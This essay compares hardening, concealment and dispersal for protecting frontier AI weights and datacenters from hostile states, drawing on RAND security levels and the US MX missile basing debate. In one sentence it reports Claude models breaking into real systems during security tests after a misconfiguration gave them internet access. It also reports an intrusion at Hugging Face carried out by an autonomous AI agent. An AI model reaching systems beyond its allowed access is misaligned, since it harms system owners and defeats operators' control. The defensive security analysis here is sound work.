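# Concealment, hardening and dispersal as ways to protect frontier AI weights and datacenters from hostile states

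## What is being protected, from whom, and the three strategies

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train and run frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, on specialised chips in very large datacenters. Governments have begun to treat these models as strategic assets, and a state that lags behind a rival has a reason to steal the rival's best model or wreck the facilities behind it. The owner can protect a target in three ways. Hardening makes it difficult to break, concealment makes it difficult to find, and dispersal spreads it over so many places that no single attack takes all of it. The United States compared the same options during the Cold War when deciding how to base its MX missile so that it would survive a Soviet first strike.

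### Weights and compute

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, and the final values are saved in a file. Anyone with that file, the model's architecture (how the numbers combine), and enough chips can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, makes the case for guarding this file above all else. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief gets the result of that spending, and of the data and research that went with it, for the price of the theft. Running the stolen model is also cheap, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's 2024 estimate (a token is about three quarters of a word). Not knowing the model's architecture is a weak obstacle, because a thief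 may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner can keep selling the model and may never notice the theft. But a single copy completely ends the owner's exclusive control, and the owner cannot get the copy back. In *Security*, a talk on datacenters and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever holds the stolen weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. Only time reduces the damage, because a model that led the field last year is worth less this year.

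The large size of the weights file helps the defender. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to leave a building, which gives a monitoring system a chance to detect the transfer. Research secrets lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that some of the field's most valuable techniques are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

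Compute consists of chips and the datacenters that power and cool them, and it is large, expensive and fixed in place. An intruder cannot copy a datacenter as they could copy weights, but an attacker can damage all or part of it. If a strike destroys a tenth of a company's chips, the company still has the rest, although a training run that depended on the lost machines may stop. The owner usually notices the damage and can rebuild with enough money and time.

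Each asset also depends on the other. Weights are useless without chips, so a thief's own compute limits how many copies of a stolen model they can run at once. Chips need the weights to run the model, so the weights have to be present, in some form, in the buildings an attacker may be trying to enter.

### Theft, sabotage and spying on progress

Theft means copying weights or research secrets without permission. It threatens secrecy but leaves the owner's machines running. Stolen weights give the thief a working model straight away, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it, while a stolen training method improves every later model the thief builds, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

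Sabotage is any act, from covert tampering to a missile strike, that stops or degrades an AI project. Compute is the obvious target, and the strikes on datacenters in the Gulf are a violent example. Weights are also vulnerable. Deleting them achieves little if the owner has a backup elsewhere, but corrupting the training data or the model itself may go unnoticed for a long time. Thiergart worries about this slow kind of sabotage when AI systems are doing much of the research on their successors. A project that loses days or weeks at that point might never regain its position, and nobody knows how long a delay would make recovery impossible.

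A state may also want only to know how far its rival has got: how many chips the rival runs, where they are, and what its unreleased models can do. Spying on progress does not directly harm weights or compute, but it defeats concealment. It can also lead to sabotage, because a government is unlikely to risk sabotaging a project unless it believes the project is close to something important. Thiergart notes that stolen research secrets also make sabotage better informed.

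These aims conflict. A thief wants the datacenter to keep running and the owner to suspect nothing, while a government that bombs the site loses whatever access its spies had there. A defender who discovers a covert intrusion often cannot tell its purpose, because the same foothold in a network can be used for copying, tampering or watching.

### The attackers and the five security levels

A hostile state's attack can range from a routine hacking operation to a national priority. RAND's researchers therefore sorted attacks by the resources behind a single operation into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), and matched each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same attacker categories to research secrets.

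| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
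| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The third row includes insiders because RAND's team judged that robust defence against them takes about as much investment as robust defence against a syndicate. A disgruntled researcher has far less than $1 million, but has legitimate access.

The step from OC4 to OC5 is the steepest on the scale. The budget rises a hundredfold, and the staff's expertise in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations is years ahead of anything public. They also have infrastructure their state has built over decades, legal cover, and the power to intercept communications. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether a frontier model faces an OC5 operation therefore depends on whether some government chooses it as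 one of those few targets.

The dollar figures probably make defenses look stronger than they are. RAND warns that the cost of building an attack from nothing is a poor guide to what a state pays, because the state already owns the tools and can reuse them. For a sense of scale, press reports credited US spy agencies with 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and the Pentagon set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

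RAND's scale rests on judgement, drawn mainly from interviews with 32 experts, who agreed far more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what the strongest states can do. The definitions are also weaker at the top. A system at SL4 will "likely" stop most attacks in its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. RAND also built the scale for theft alone. Its list of 38 ways to reach the weights includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, but only as routes to the file, so a datacenter could meet every SL5 requirement and still burn down after a drone attack.

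Companies don't publish which security level they have reached, so their progress is uncertain. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force of about forty people on reaching SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have elements of SL4, and that some were well below the rest. This is one informed person's impression, and it is now a year and a half old. If it was roughly right, most developers at the time could not have kept out even a routine operation by a leading intelligence service.

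### Hardening, concealment and dispersal

Hardening makes a target difficult to break into or destroy, even when the attacker knows what and where it is. Concealment keeps the attacker from learning where the target is, or which of many candidates is the real one. Dispersal spreads the asset over many sites so that no single attack takes all of it.

The three strategies can be distinguished by imagining an attacker with an accurate map of every site and what it holds. Concealment is the protection lost once the attacker has the map. Hardening is the difficulty the attacker still has in breaking a given site. The benefit of dispersal is whatever the owner still has elsewhere after the attacker succeeds at one site.

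A bunker with a public address is protected only by hardening, since attackers can already find it. An unmarked warehouse with weak locks relies on concealment. It may be quite safe for years, but it loses all its protection once somebody identifies it, and its owners may not know when that happens.

Encrypting a file on a known server counts as hardening under these definitions, although in ordinary speech encryption hides things. The attacker knows which server and file to go for, but still has to break the encryption or find the key. The key also needs protecting, and its owner can harden it by keeping it in a tamper-resistant device or conceal it by keeping it somewhere nobody would think to look. Encryption protects weights less well when the model is in use than when it is in storage, because ordinary computation needs them in decrypted form.

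If an owner has ten identical, publicly known sites but keeps the real asset at only one, the strategy is concealment, although the number of sites makes it look like dispersal. The other nine sites are decoys, and the owner depends on location uncertainty, meaning the attacker doesn't know which site is real.

An example shows why the distinction between decoys and dispersal matters. Suppose that the attacker can destroy any three of ten sites. If one site is real and nine are decoys, it has a 30 per cent chance of destroying everything and a 70 per cent chance of destroying nothing. If the owner instead puts a tenth of the asset in each of ten real sites, the attacker is certain to destroy 30 per cent of it. The average loss is the same. But if an informant identifies the real site among the decoys, the attacker is certain to destroy everything with a single strike, whereas dispersal doesn't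 depend on keeping such a secret. Dispersal does cost more if a decoy is cheaper than a real site.

That calculation applies to destruction, not theft. Storing complete copies of a weight file in ten buildings makes the file almost impossible to destroy, but it also gives a thief ten places to steal it from. RAND therefore recommends that, from SL2 upwards, owners gather all copies of the weights onto a small number of closely monitored systems.

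Most real defences mix the strategies. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is mostly hardening, but it also includes honeypots, which are decoy systems that lure intruders into revealing themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle for protecting research secrets. Each employee sees only part of the whole, so one planted recruit cannot steal everything. This is a form of dispersal across people rather than sites.

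### What has been stolen so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advisers from more than thirty countries, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also said that AI datacenters might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

RAND counts one, arguably two, earlier cases in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. They involved a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both companies had already given the weights to selected outsiders, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had to break in.

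Several incidents in 2026 come closer. In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets for others, carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

The breaches at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers, involved model weights. On 6 October the attackers used stolen internal credentials to read secrets that a few customers had stored. Later that month they broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines, and on 24 October they used that access to run their own jobs there. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese-language summary of the company's notice, the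 exposed data included fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also lists model weights among the affected data, while Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, refers more vaguely to datasets and "other AI-related data".

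This is the nearest thing to a confirmed weight theft on the public record, but it differs considerably from the case that worries governments. The attackers were a criminal group seeking money. According to 杨, they wanted access tokens to resell to people looking for computing power at someone else's expense, and the weights were half-finished customer models. The attack is still instructive because they got in through a supplier, and a frontier developer that rents its machines from a cloud company has the same kind of exposure.

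States may not always need the weight file. They can also use distillation, which means training one's own model on the answers of a stronger one. This copies some of the stronger model's abilities through its public service, so guarding the weight file does not prevent it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation and named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

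No state has yet been publicly caught with a stolen copy of a frontier model's weights. This is limited evidence that no state has stolen them, because advanced intruders typically go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

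## How the United States compared ways to protect its missiles

Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, American officials compared hardening, concealment and dispersal in detail as ways to protect land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They feared destruction rather than theft, so their debate is more relevant to datacenters than to model weights. In the late 1970s the country had 1,054 ICBMs in underground silos, as well as missile-carrying submarines and long-range bombers. All three forces were meant to strike back after a Soviet first strike, and missiles that the Soviets could destroy in their silos did not serve that purpose.

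### Why accuracy undid the hardened silo

A silo is a shaft of reinforced concrete with a heavy door. Engineers measure its hardness by the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). They space silos far enough apart that one warhead cannot destroy two.

Hardness forces the attacker to land closer. An example in the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's technical advisory agency, shows the relationship. A one-megaton warhead produces a pressure of 600 psi at a distance of 1,800 feet, so it has to land within 1,800 feet to destroy a structure built to withstand 600 psi. That distance is the lethal radius. Analysts describe a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of its warheads land. If the CEP is also 1,800 feet, the structure has an even chance of surviving.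 The general formula, for a warhead that works, is:

Chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

Because CEP is squared in the formula, the chance of destruction rises quickly as accuracy improves. It reaches 94 per cent at a CEP of 900 feet. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979) assumed a CEP of 500 feet for Soviet missiles in the 1990s, at which the structure would survive about one attempt in 8,000.

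Hardening silos cannot keep up with improvements in missile accuracy. Close to a nuclear explosion, pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so a silo must withstand eight times the pressure to halve the distance at which a warhead destroys it. An attacker can cancel that gain by halving its missiles' median miss distance (CEP).

The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) dates the search for a better way to base missiles to the mid-1960s, and says it became more urgent when the Soviet Union deployed a missile aimed at the control centres of the American force. During the 1970s the Soviets put several accurate warheads on each of their newer missiles. Soule and Davison, of the Congressional Budget Office, expected that by the early to middle 1980s the Soviets could destroy more than 90 per cent of American ICBMs with about 2,000 of their 6,000 or more warheads.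 The two concluded that making silos harder was "no longer viable".

*Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981) summarized for Congress the case made by some analysts that the danger was only theoretical. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had flown an ICBM over the North Pole, so unmapped variations in gravity and magnetism might push warheads off course. The first explosions would disable other warheads arriving nearby, an effect called fratricide. Thousands of warheads would also have to arrive on a precise schedule, which nobody could rehearse.

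The Air Force and the intelligence agencies replied that the errors were known well enough from satellites, ground surveys and two decades of test flights. Supporters of a new base added that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed about the silos, whether or not it was true. But Soviet planners had the same reasons for doubt as the American sceptics, which weakens that argument. Soule and Davison granted that such uncertainties could help to deter an attack.

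### Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

The Air Force was developing a new ICBM, the MX, which would carry ten warheads and be more accurate than the Minuteman, the main missile then in service. In 1976 Congress told the Department of Defense to give the MX a base on land that could survive an attack. The department eventually compared 30 basing concepts, from airships and missiles in orbit to railways and hard tunnels, against eleven criteria that included endurance, technical risk, cost and distance from the public. According to Sevin's history of the search, *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (2019), the department found no negative features in its preferred system. This is weak evidence for the system, since the department published the comparison to explain a choice it had already made.

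In 1979, President Carter's administration chose multiple protective shelters, a plan critics called a shell game. The Air Force planned to build 200 clusters in the desert valleys of Nevada and Utah, each with 23 concrete shelters about a mile apart. One shelter in each cluster would hold an MX missile and the other 22 would hold decoys. A Soviet commander who did not know which shelters held missiles would have to aim at least one warhead at every shelter.

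This plan used concealment with decoys rather than dispersal, since only 200 of the shelters held missiles. The shelters were fairly hard, but they only had to survive an explosion at the next shelter, not a direct hit.

A truck weighing 1.6 million pounds when loaded would drive around each cluster and back up to every shelter, to hide from the Soviets which one held the missile. The crew would leave the missile at one shelter and go through the same motions with a decoy at the rest. The decoy, called a mass simulator, weighed as much as the missile and its launcher, about 500,000 pounds. The truck had room for two loads, so the crew could swap the missile and a decoy under cover.

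Soule and Davison described a similar routine for an earlier design with vertical shelters. Crews would fake repairs at shelters that held no missile. Decoys would give off the same heat, noise and chemical traces as a missile, and every shelter would draw the same electricity and exchange signals with the launch control centres at random times. These measures would cost more than $900 million, less than 3 per cent of the price of the system, but the rest of the system depended on them.

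An early version of the plan offered some protection if the missiles' locations leaked. While Soviet warheads were in flight, the trucks could have dashed from one shelter to another, making any stolen list of locations out of date. The Pentagon removed that ability in April 1980, according to *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress. A truck already on the road could still reach a shelter in time, but most missiles would have stayed where the Soviets last found them.

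### Location uncertainty as an engineering problem

The Air Force called the task of keeping its missiles' locations secret the "preservation of location uncertainty". The Office of Technology Assessment judged that this amounted to a new technology, because a missile's location can be detected in so many ways.

The missile's weight tilts the ground by thousandths of an inch, and moving the missile sends out seismic waves. Its equipment gives off heat, hums and interferes with radio. The rocket fuel leaks chemicals into the air, and the warheads emit gamma rays and neutrons. The metal distorts the local magnetic field and reflects radar. The sway of the truck on a bend could show whether it was carrying a real load. Crews could also reveal the missile's location by behaving differently at the shelter that held it, or an observer could work it out by piecing together many harmless details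 over months.

Some of these signatures fade quickly. The magnetic signal falls with the cube of the distance, so it is more than a million times stronger at 100 feet than at two miles. A spy would need a sensor close to the shelter to detect it, and the Air Force planned to fence off only 2.5 acres around each shelter and leave the land between them open to the public. Seismic waves, however, travel for miles. The worst case was a signature that a satellite could detect, because fences and patrols would not help.

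The Air Force's engineers tried to eliminate each signature through design, for instance by using non-magnetic materials. Where they could not, they would shield it, mask it with noise or copy it in the decoys. Security patrols would search the roads and the ground near the shelters for planted sensors. The roads needed particular care because, if the shelters stood in a line and a hidden sensor could tell a truck carrying the missile from one on a decoy run, a single sensor halfway along would show which half of the cluster held the missile.

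The Office of Technology Assessment did not think it was physically impossible to make missiles indistinguishable from decoys, but it had three doubts. First, nobody had done anything like it, and the Navy's experience of hiding submarines was of limited use because submarines don't have to resemble decoys and their hunters are much farther away. Second, small details mattered, so nobody could be confident until the Air Force had tested full-scale equipment, which it planned to do from late 1982 through 1983. Third, the Soviets could work out which missiles were real without the Americans finding out. Even if engineers dealt with scores of signatures, a single one they missed could expose the whole force.

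Several things limited the danger from Soviet efforts to find the missiles. Finding a few would not threaten the rest, and the people running the system would probably notice its flaws before outsiders did. Soviet leaders would also have taken a serious risk by starting a nuclear war based on their own inferences about where the missiles were. Soule and Davison still thought the danger could never disappear, because sensors would keep improving. They reported that the Air Force planned a permanent programme to look for new ways of finding the missiles and to counter them, like the one the Navy already ran for its submarines.

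### The shelter arithmetic

The system depended heavily on hiding which shelters held missiles. The Air Force sized it for an attack by about 3,000 accurate warheads, and the Office of Technology Assessment assumed that each warhead had an 85 per cent chance of reaching and destroying its target. If the Soviets aimed one warhead at each of 3,000 shelters, they would destroy 3,000 × 0.85 = 2,550 on average, leaving 2,050 of the 4,600 shelters, or 44.6 per cent. Because the 200 missiles were spread at random among the shelters, an average of 89 would survive.

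If the Soviets knew where all 200 missiles were, they could send two warheads to each, 400 in all. A missile would survive only if both failed, a chance of 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent, so about four or five missiles would remain. The Soviets would have done far more damage with less than a seventh of the warheads.

A partial leak also reduces the number of missiles that survive. If the Soviets learn which half of each cluster holds the missile, they can ignore 2,300 shelters. They have enough warheads to hit each of the others once and 700 of them a second time. About 22 missiles survive instead of 89, a reduction of three quarters.

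The other danger was a larger Soviet arsenal. The Office of Technology Assessment projected the trends of the 1970s and estimated that the Soviets could aim up to 7,000 warheads at the MX by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. To be sure that 100 missiles would survive an attack in 1990, the United States would need about 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters.

| Warheads aimed at the MX | Shelters | Missiles | Do the Soviets know the locations? | Missiles surviving, on average |
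|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4,600 | 200 | No | 89 |
| 3,000 | 4,600 | 200 | Which half of each cluster | 22 |
| 400 | 4,600 | 200 | Yes | 4 or 5 |
| 7,000 | 4,600 | 200 | No | 17 |
| 7,000 | 8,250 | 359 | No | 100 |
| 12,000 | 12,500 | 544 | No | 100 |

These figures are averages, but chance would not move the number of surviving missiles far from them. For a system designed to save 100 missiles out of 310, Soule and Davison estimated a 10 per cent chance that fewer than 80 would survive. The projections of Soviet warheads were far less certain. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the Soviets might prefer to spend their money on protecting their own missiles, which the MX would threaten.

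### What the shelters would cost

When each side can respond to the other by building more, it matters who pays more for each step. The cost-exchange ratio measures this by dividing what the attacker must spend to overcome a unit of defence by what that unit cost the defender. If the ratio is above one, the defender can keep up while spending less than the attacker.

A rough comparison can use warheads instead of dollars. The Soviets would need two warheads to destroy an MX missile in a silo. Each MX carried ten warheads, so they would use one for every five they destroyed. With the shelters, they would need 23 warheads per missile, or 2.3 for each one they destroyed.

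Soule and Davison estimated that adding a large warhead to the Soviet force would cost up to $8 million, and that the American response, slightly more than one shelter and a fraction of a missile, would cost about $3 million. The Soviet Union would therefore spend up to 2.7 times as much as the United States, which looks like a comfortable margin for the defender.

This comparison is less favourable than it first appears. The Soviet figure came from an American defence secretary's 1974 estimate of what new Soviet missiles would cost in American dollars. The Soviets could also have spent less by putting more, smaller warheads on each missile. Responding to each extra warhead would cost the United States $1.4 million to $1.8 million, but Soule and Davison gave no Soviet price for comparison. Their $3 million is also only the cost of adding to an existing system. Dividing the price of the whole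 system by its 5,500 shelters gives $6.3 million each, and many of the Soviet warheads it had to absorb were already built. If the missiles' locations leaked, two warheads costing at most $16 million together would probably destroy a missile whose share of the system had cost $112 million.

Soule and Davison did not expect the cost ratio to settle the matter. The Soviets had probably spent more on air defence than the United States had spent on getting its bombers past it, but had continued anyway. A government that badly wants to be able to destroy a target may accept an unfavourable cost ratio.

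The estimated cost of the whole system depended on the Soviet arsenal. The basic version, with 310 missiles and 5,500 shelters, would cost $34.7 billion in 1980 dollars, including 12.5 years of operation, and would save 100 missiles from a Soviet force of 5,928 warheads. A treaty that cut the Soviet force to about 3,900 warheads would reduce the cost to $27 billion. If the Soviets built 23,000 small warheads, the United States would need about 21,000 shelters and the cost would rise to $63 billion.

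The Office of Technology Assessment reached similar figures in 1981. It estimated $43.5 billion for the Air Force's 4,600 shelters, including operation to the year 2000, and $62.4 billion for the 8,250 that the country might need by 1990. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for buying a system of about that larger size was within 10 per cent of the Office of Technology Assessment's, but this is not an independent check because the two offices had coordinated their assumptions. The General Accounting Office reported that the Air Force's estimate was about $70 billion with expected inflation. It warned Congress that nobody could predict the final size or cost without a treaty limiting Soviet warheads.

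Timing was also a problem, because shelters protect very little until they outnumber the warheads aimed at them. Soule and Davison calculated that the first 2,500 shelters, nearly half of their basic system, would save only about 150 of the 1,000 warheads that system was meant to save. To have 8,250 shelters by 1990, the government would have had to commit by about 1983, before it could know how many warheads the Soviets were building.

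### Submarines, aircraft and the other feasible options

The Office of Technology Assessment found five basing modes that seemed feasible and gave the missiles a reasonable chance of surviving. It declined to recommend one because the choice depended on which risks Congress preferred to accept.

| Basing mode | What it relied on | Estimated cost to 2000, in 1980 dollars | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
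| Shelters | Concealment among known sites | $43.5 billion, rising with the Soviet arsenal | The secret might leak |
| Shelters with missile defence | Concealment, plus shooting down the first warhead aimed at each missile | $10–15 billion more than the shelters alone, against the 1990 threat | The defence unit also had to stay hidden, and a treaty limited such weapons |
| Launch under attack | Firing before Soviet warheads arrived | About $20 billion less than the others | The president would have minutes to decide |
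| Small submarines | Concealment by movement | $39.2 billion | None ready before about 1990 |
| Aircraft | Warning, then dispersal in the air | About $40 billion | Minutes to take off, and hours before landing |

The submarine plan called for 51 small vessels with four missiles each, about 28 of them at sea at any time, within 1,000 to 1,500 nautical miles of the American coast. Submarines are not hardened, so an enemy that finds one can destroy it. They are protected by moving through a very large area, which soon makes any knowledge of their position out of date. A missile in a shelter would have moved only a few times a year, so a Soviet spy who located it could have used the information months later.

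Concealing missiles at sea also meant that the cost of the fleet would not rise with the Soviet arsenal, because extra warheads would not help the Soviets as long as they could not find the submarines. Each submarine would be safe from the day it sailed, while the shelters would be vulnerable until nearly all of them were complete. The Office of Technology Assessment found no existing or expected technology that promised an effective attack on the fleet.

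The office still worried that an unexpected Soviet breakthrough in finding submarines might expose both the new fleet and the existing missile submarines. Together they would have carried well over half of American strategic forces. But the office thought the two fleets differed enough that one method might not work against both. Three shipyards with no experience of submarines would also have had to learn to build them. The Air Force opposed the idea. According to Medalia, the Navy was uninterested, and some believed this was partly because the idea might threaten its Trident submarine programme.

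Aircraft came closer to true dispersal. About 75 wide-bodied jets, each carrying two missiles, would have waited at airfields in the central United States and taken off as soon as sensors detected an attack. Once the jets had spread out, the Soviets would have had to bombard about a million square miles to destroy them, which would have taken many more large missiles than they had. But the planes would have depended on a few minutes of warning, as the bomber force did, and would have had to land after five to eight hours. Keeping them in the air all the time would have raised the cost to between $80 billion and $100 billion. Building thousands of spare airfields would have added as much as $30 billion.

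### How the search ended

People in Nevada and Utah had good reason to object to the shelters. The Office of Technology Assessment expected up to 250,000 people, including 25,000 to 40,000 construction workers, to move into valleys that the Air Force had chosen because few people lived there. Construction would directly disturb about 200 square miles, but thousands of square miles of grazing land might become useless because the desert recovers slowly and the shelters would form a wide grid. The Air Force had not yet settled what restrictions farmers, miners and Native American communities with land claims would face.

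Nevada and Utah both filed comments on the Air Force's environmental studies. Senators Paul Laxalt of Nevada and Jake Garn of Utah published a report in June 1981, which Medalia lists among the calls to reconsider launching on warning, an option that required no new land. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that putting half of the shelters in Texas and New Mexico would ease the burden on Nevada and Utah but cost 7 to 10 per cent more.

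Ronald Reagan had criticised the plan in his 1980 campaign, apparently because of its social and environmental effects, its cost and its complexity. In September 1981 the leading alternative was a smaller version with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. It would have kept most of the plan's complexity but little of its protection, because an attack with 2,000 warheads, two for each shelter, would have left about two missiles. In October 1981 Reagan cancelled the shelters altogether.

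Planners then returned to hardening. A panel under the physicist Charles Townes recommended more work on bases deep underground and on closely spaced silos. Deep bases relied on the rock above the missile for protection, but the Office of Technology Assessment had already pointed out that a launch would probably come several days after the order. Designers of the deep bases never got beyond preliminary work.

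Closely spaced basing, or "dense pack", relied on fratricide, in which the first warheads to explode disable those arriving behind them. Engineers would build extremely hard silos close together to produce this effect, and the surviving missiles would launch between waves of the Soviet attack. Nobody had observed the effects the plan depended on in a large attack. Townes himself seems to have had second thoughts, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, convened a special panel to criticise the idea. The administration proposed it in November 1982, and Congress refused to fund it that December.

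Superhard silos had stronger experimental support. Tests on models showed that reinforced concrete could absorb much more shock than engineers had assumed, and that dry soils weakened the shock before it reached the silo. Sevin, who describes this research in detail, reports that designers thought they could make silos 50 to 100 times harder than those of the Minuteman. By the cube rule, that would make the lethal radius about four times smaller, so a Soviet missile with a CEP of 500 feet would need one of roughly 125 feet to be as dangerous as before. Advocates thought this improvement would be expensive and uncertain for the Soviets. Critics replied that the Soviets would eventually achieve it, and the critics' view prevailed.

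A second presidential commission, led by Brent Scowcroft, broke the deadlock in 1983 by separating the choice of missile from the question of how to protect it. It recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos as an interim measure and developing a small single-warhead missile that might be carried on hardened vehicles. A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 1986 that the small missile could be based survivably, but at high cost. The United States never built it. According to *Echoes That Never Were* (Pomeroy, 2006), the country has never deployed a mobile ICBM, and hardened, widely spaced silos remained its standard base.

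Starting in 1986, the Air Force put 50 MX missiles, by then renamed Peacekeeper, into Minuteman silos. They were no safer there than the missiles whose vulnerability had started the search. The government could accept this because it still had its bombers and submarines. Soule and Davison had argued in 1979 that vulnerable silos would not compromise the whole deterrent, because ICBMs were only one part of it. The Air Force began to retire the Peacekeepers in 2003 and finished in September 2005.

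## Hardening model weights against theft

Stealing model weights takes more steps than destroying a missile silo, which only requires a warhead to explode close enough. The thief has to reach the weights, obtain them in readable form and move several terabytes out of the building, preferably undetected. The owner can stop the theft at any of these steps, even if the thief knows exactly which machines hold the weights.

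### What each measure blocks

Besides keeping few copies of the weights, an owner can limit how many people can access them, so there are fewer people to bribe, threaten or deceive. Thiergart said in 2025 that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected them to phase this out.

Brundage points out in the 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that almost no use of a model, even by researchers at the company that built it, requires direct access to the weights. People can send the model questions and read its answers through an interface on a guarded server. This stops an employee from simply copying the weights, but it does not stop an intruder who takes control of the server. Companies can also require two people to approve any transfer of the weights, so that a lone spy needs an accomplice.

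Weight files are large, so limiting outgoing data can make them slow to steal. If all traffic leaves through hardware that cannot pass more than a fixed number of bits per second, even an attacker who controls every computer inside cannot exceed that rate. For copying a two-terabyte file to take at least a year, the cap must be about 500 kilobits per second. This is slower than a poor home connection, but it can carry about 16,000 tokens of text per second, which is plenty for a few hundred people working with the model.

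A cap like this would not work for a popular public service. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about four terabytes of text, so a cap loose enough for its customers would also let a two-terabyte file out in half a day. Even for internal use, the owner has to set the cap lower than this calculation suggests, because a thief might accept a compressed, slightly worse copy.

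A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. The owner can use one to send software and questions to the machines that hold the weights, and no attacker can bring data back through it, whatever software they control. The model's answers need a second link pointing outwards. Because data can leave only through that link, the defenders can cap how much data passes through it and monitor it most closely.

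An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary office systems. This blocks hackers working from abroad, who otherwise run little risk of arrest, but not people or equipment that enter the building. Brundage cites the example of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Israel and the United States sabotaged despite serious Iranian precautions, in an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

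Isolation can also fail through ordinary mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". The test environment was not meant to protect weights, but a similar misconfiguration would also break the isolation of a network that is.

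Confidential computing protects weights while the model is running by decrypting them only inside the processor. The chip receives the decryption key only after attestation, in which it uses a secret key fixed in its hardware to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The server around the chip cannot read the chip's memory, so an attacker who takes over the server, or a dishonest administrator, finds only encrypted data.

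Anthropic, which published a report on confidential computing with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes it as one part of a broader effort to protect weights. Support among chip makers is uneven. Jang noted in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPU chips did not yet support it, and that Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. If a developer uses the same weights on several kinds of chip, the weights are only as secure as they are on the least protected kind.

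Attackers can infer secrets, such as encryption keys, from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy study that drew on 21 experts, concluded that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks.

Vetting staff guards against theft by people with legitimate access. Thiergart gave the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Background checks may reveal debts, false identities or ties to a foreign government, and continued monitoring may catch someone whose circumstances change after hiring. Neither reliably detects a careful spy with a clean record, so companies also need two-person rules.

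To guard against hardware tampered with before delivery, buyers can examine samples, trace where parts came from and buy from more than one supplier. A backdoor in a chip, cable or cooling unit could bypass most other security measures, because the software enforcing them runs on equipment it cannot fully inspect. IAPS found that AI datacenters depend on some components made in China and recommended moving production of the key ones elsewhere.

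### From RAND's benchmark to a draft standard

RAND's 2024 study set the benchmark for later designs. Its SL5 measures included a completely isolated network, strict limits on any external connection, and demanding checks on suppliers. RAND also recommended starting work on physical limits on outgoing data, and on special hardware that would hold the weights and offer only an interface for using them. It gave companies a target without detailing how to meet it, and warned that sufficient security would take much more investment than companies were on course to make.

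According to Thiergart, a developer can work towards SL4 largely by itself, but reaching SL5 requires AI companies, cloud providers and the government to build a solution together.

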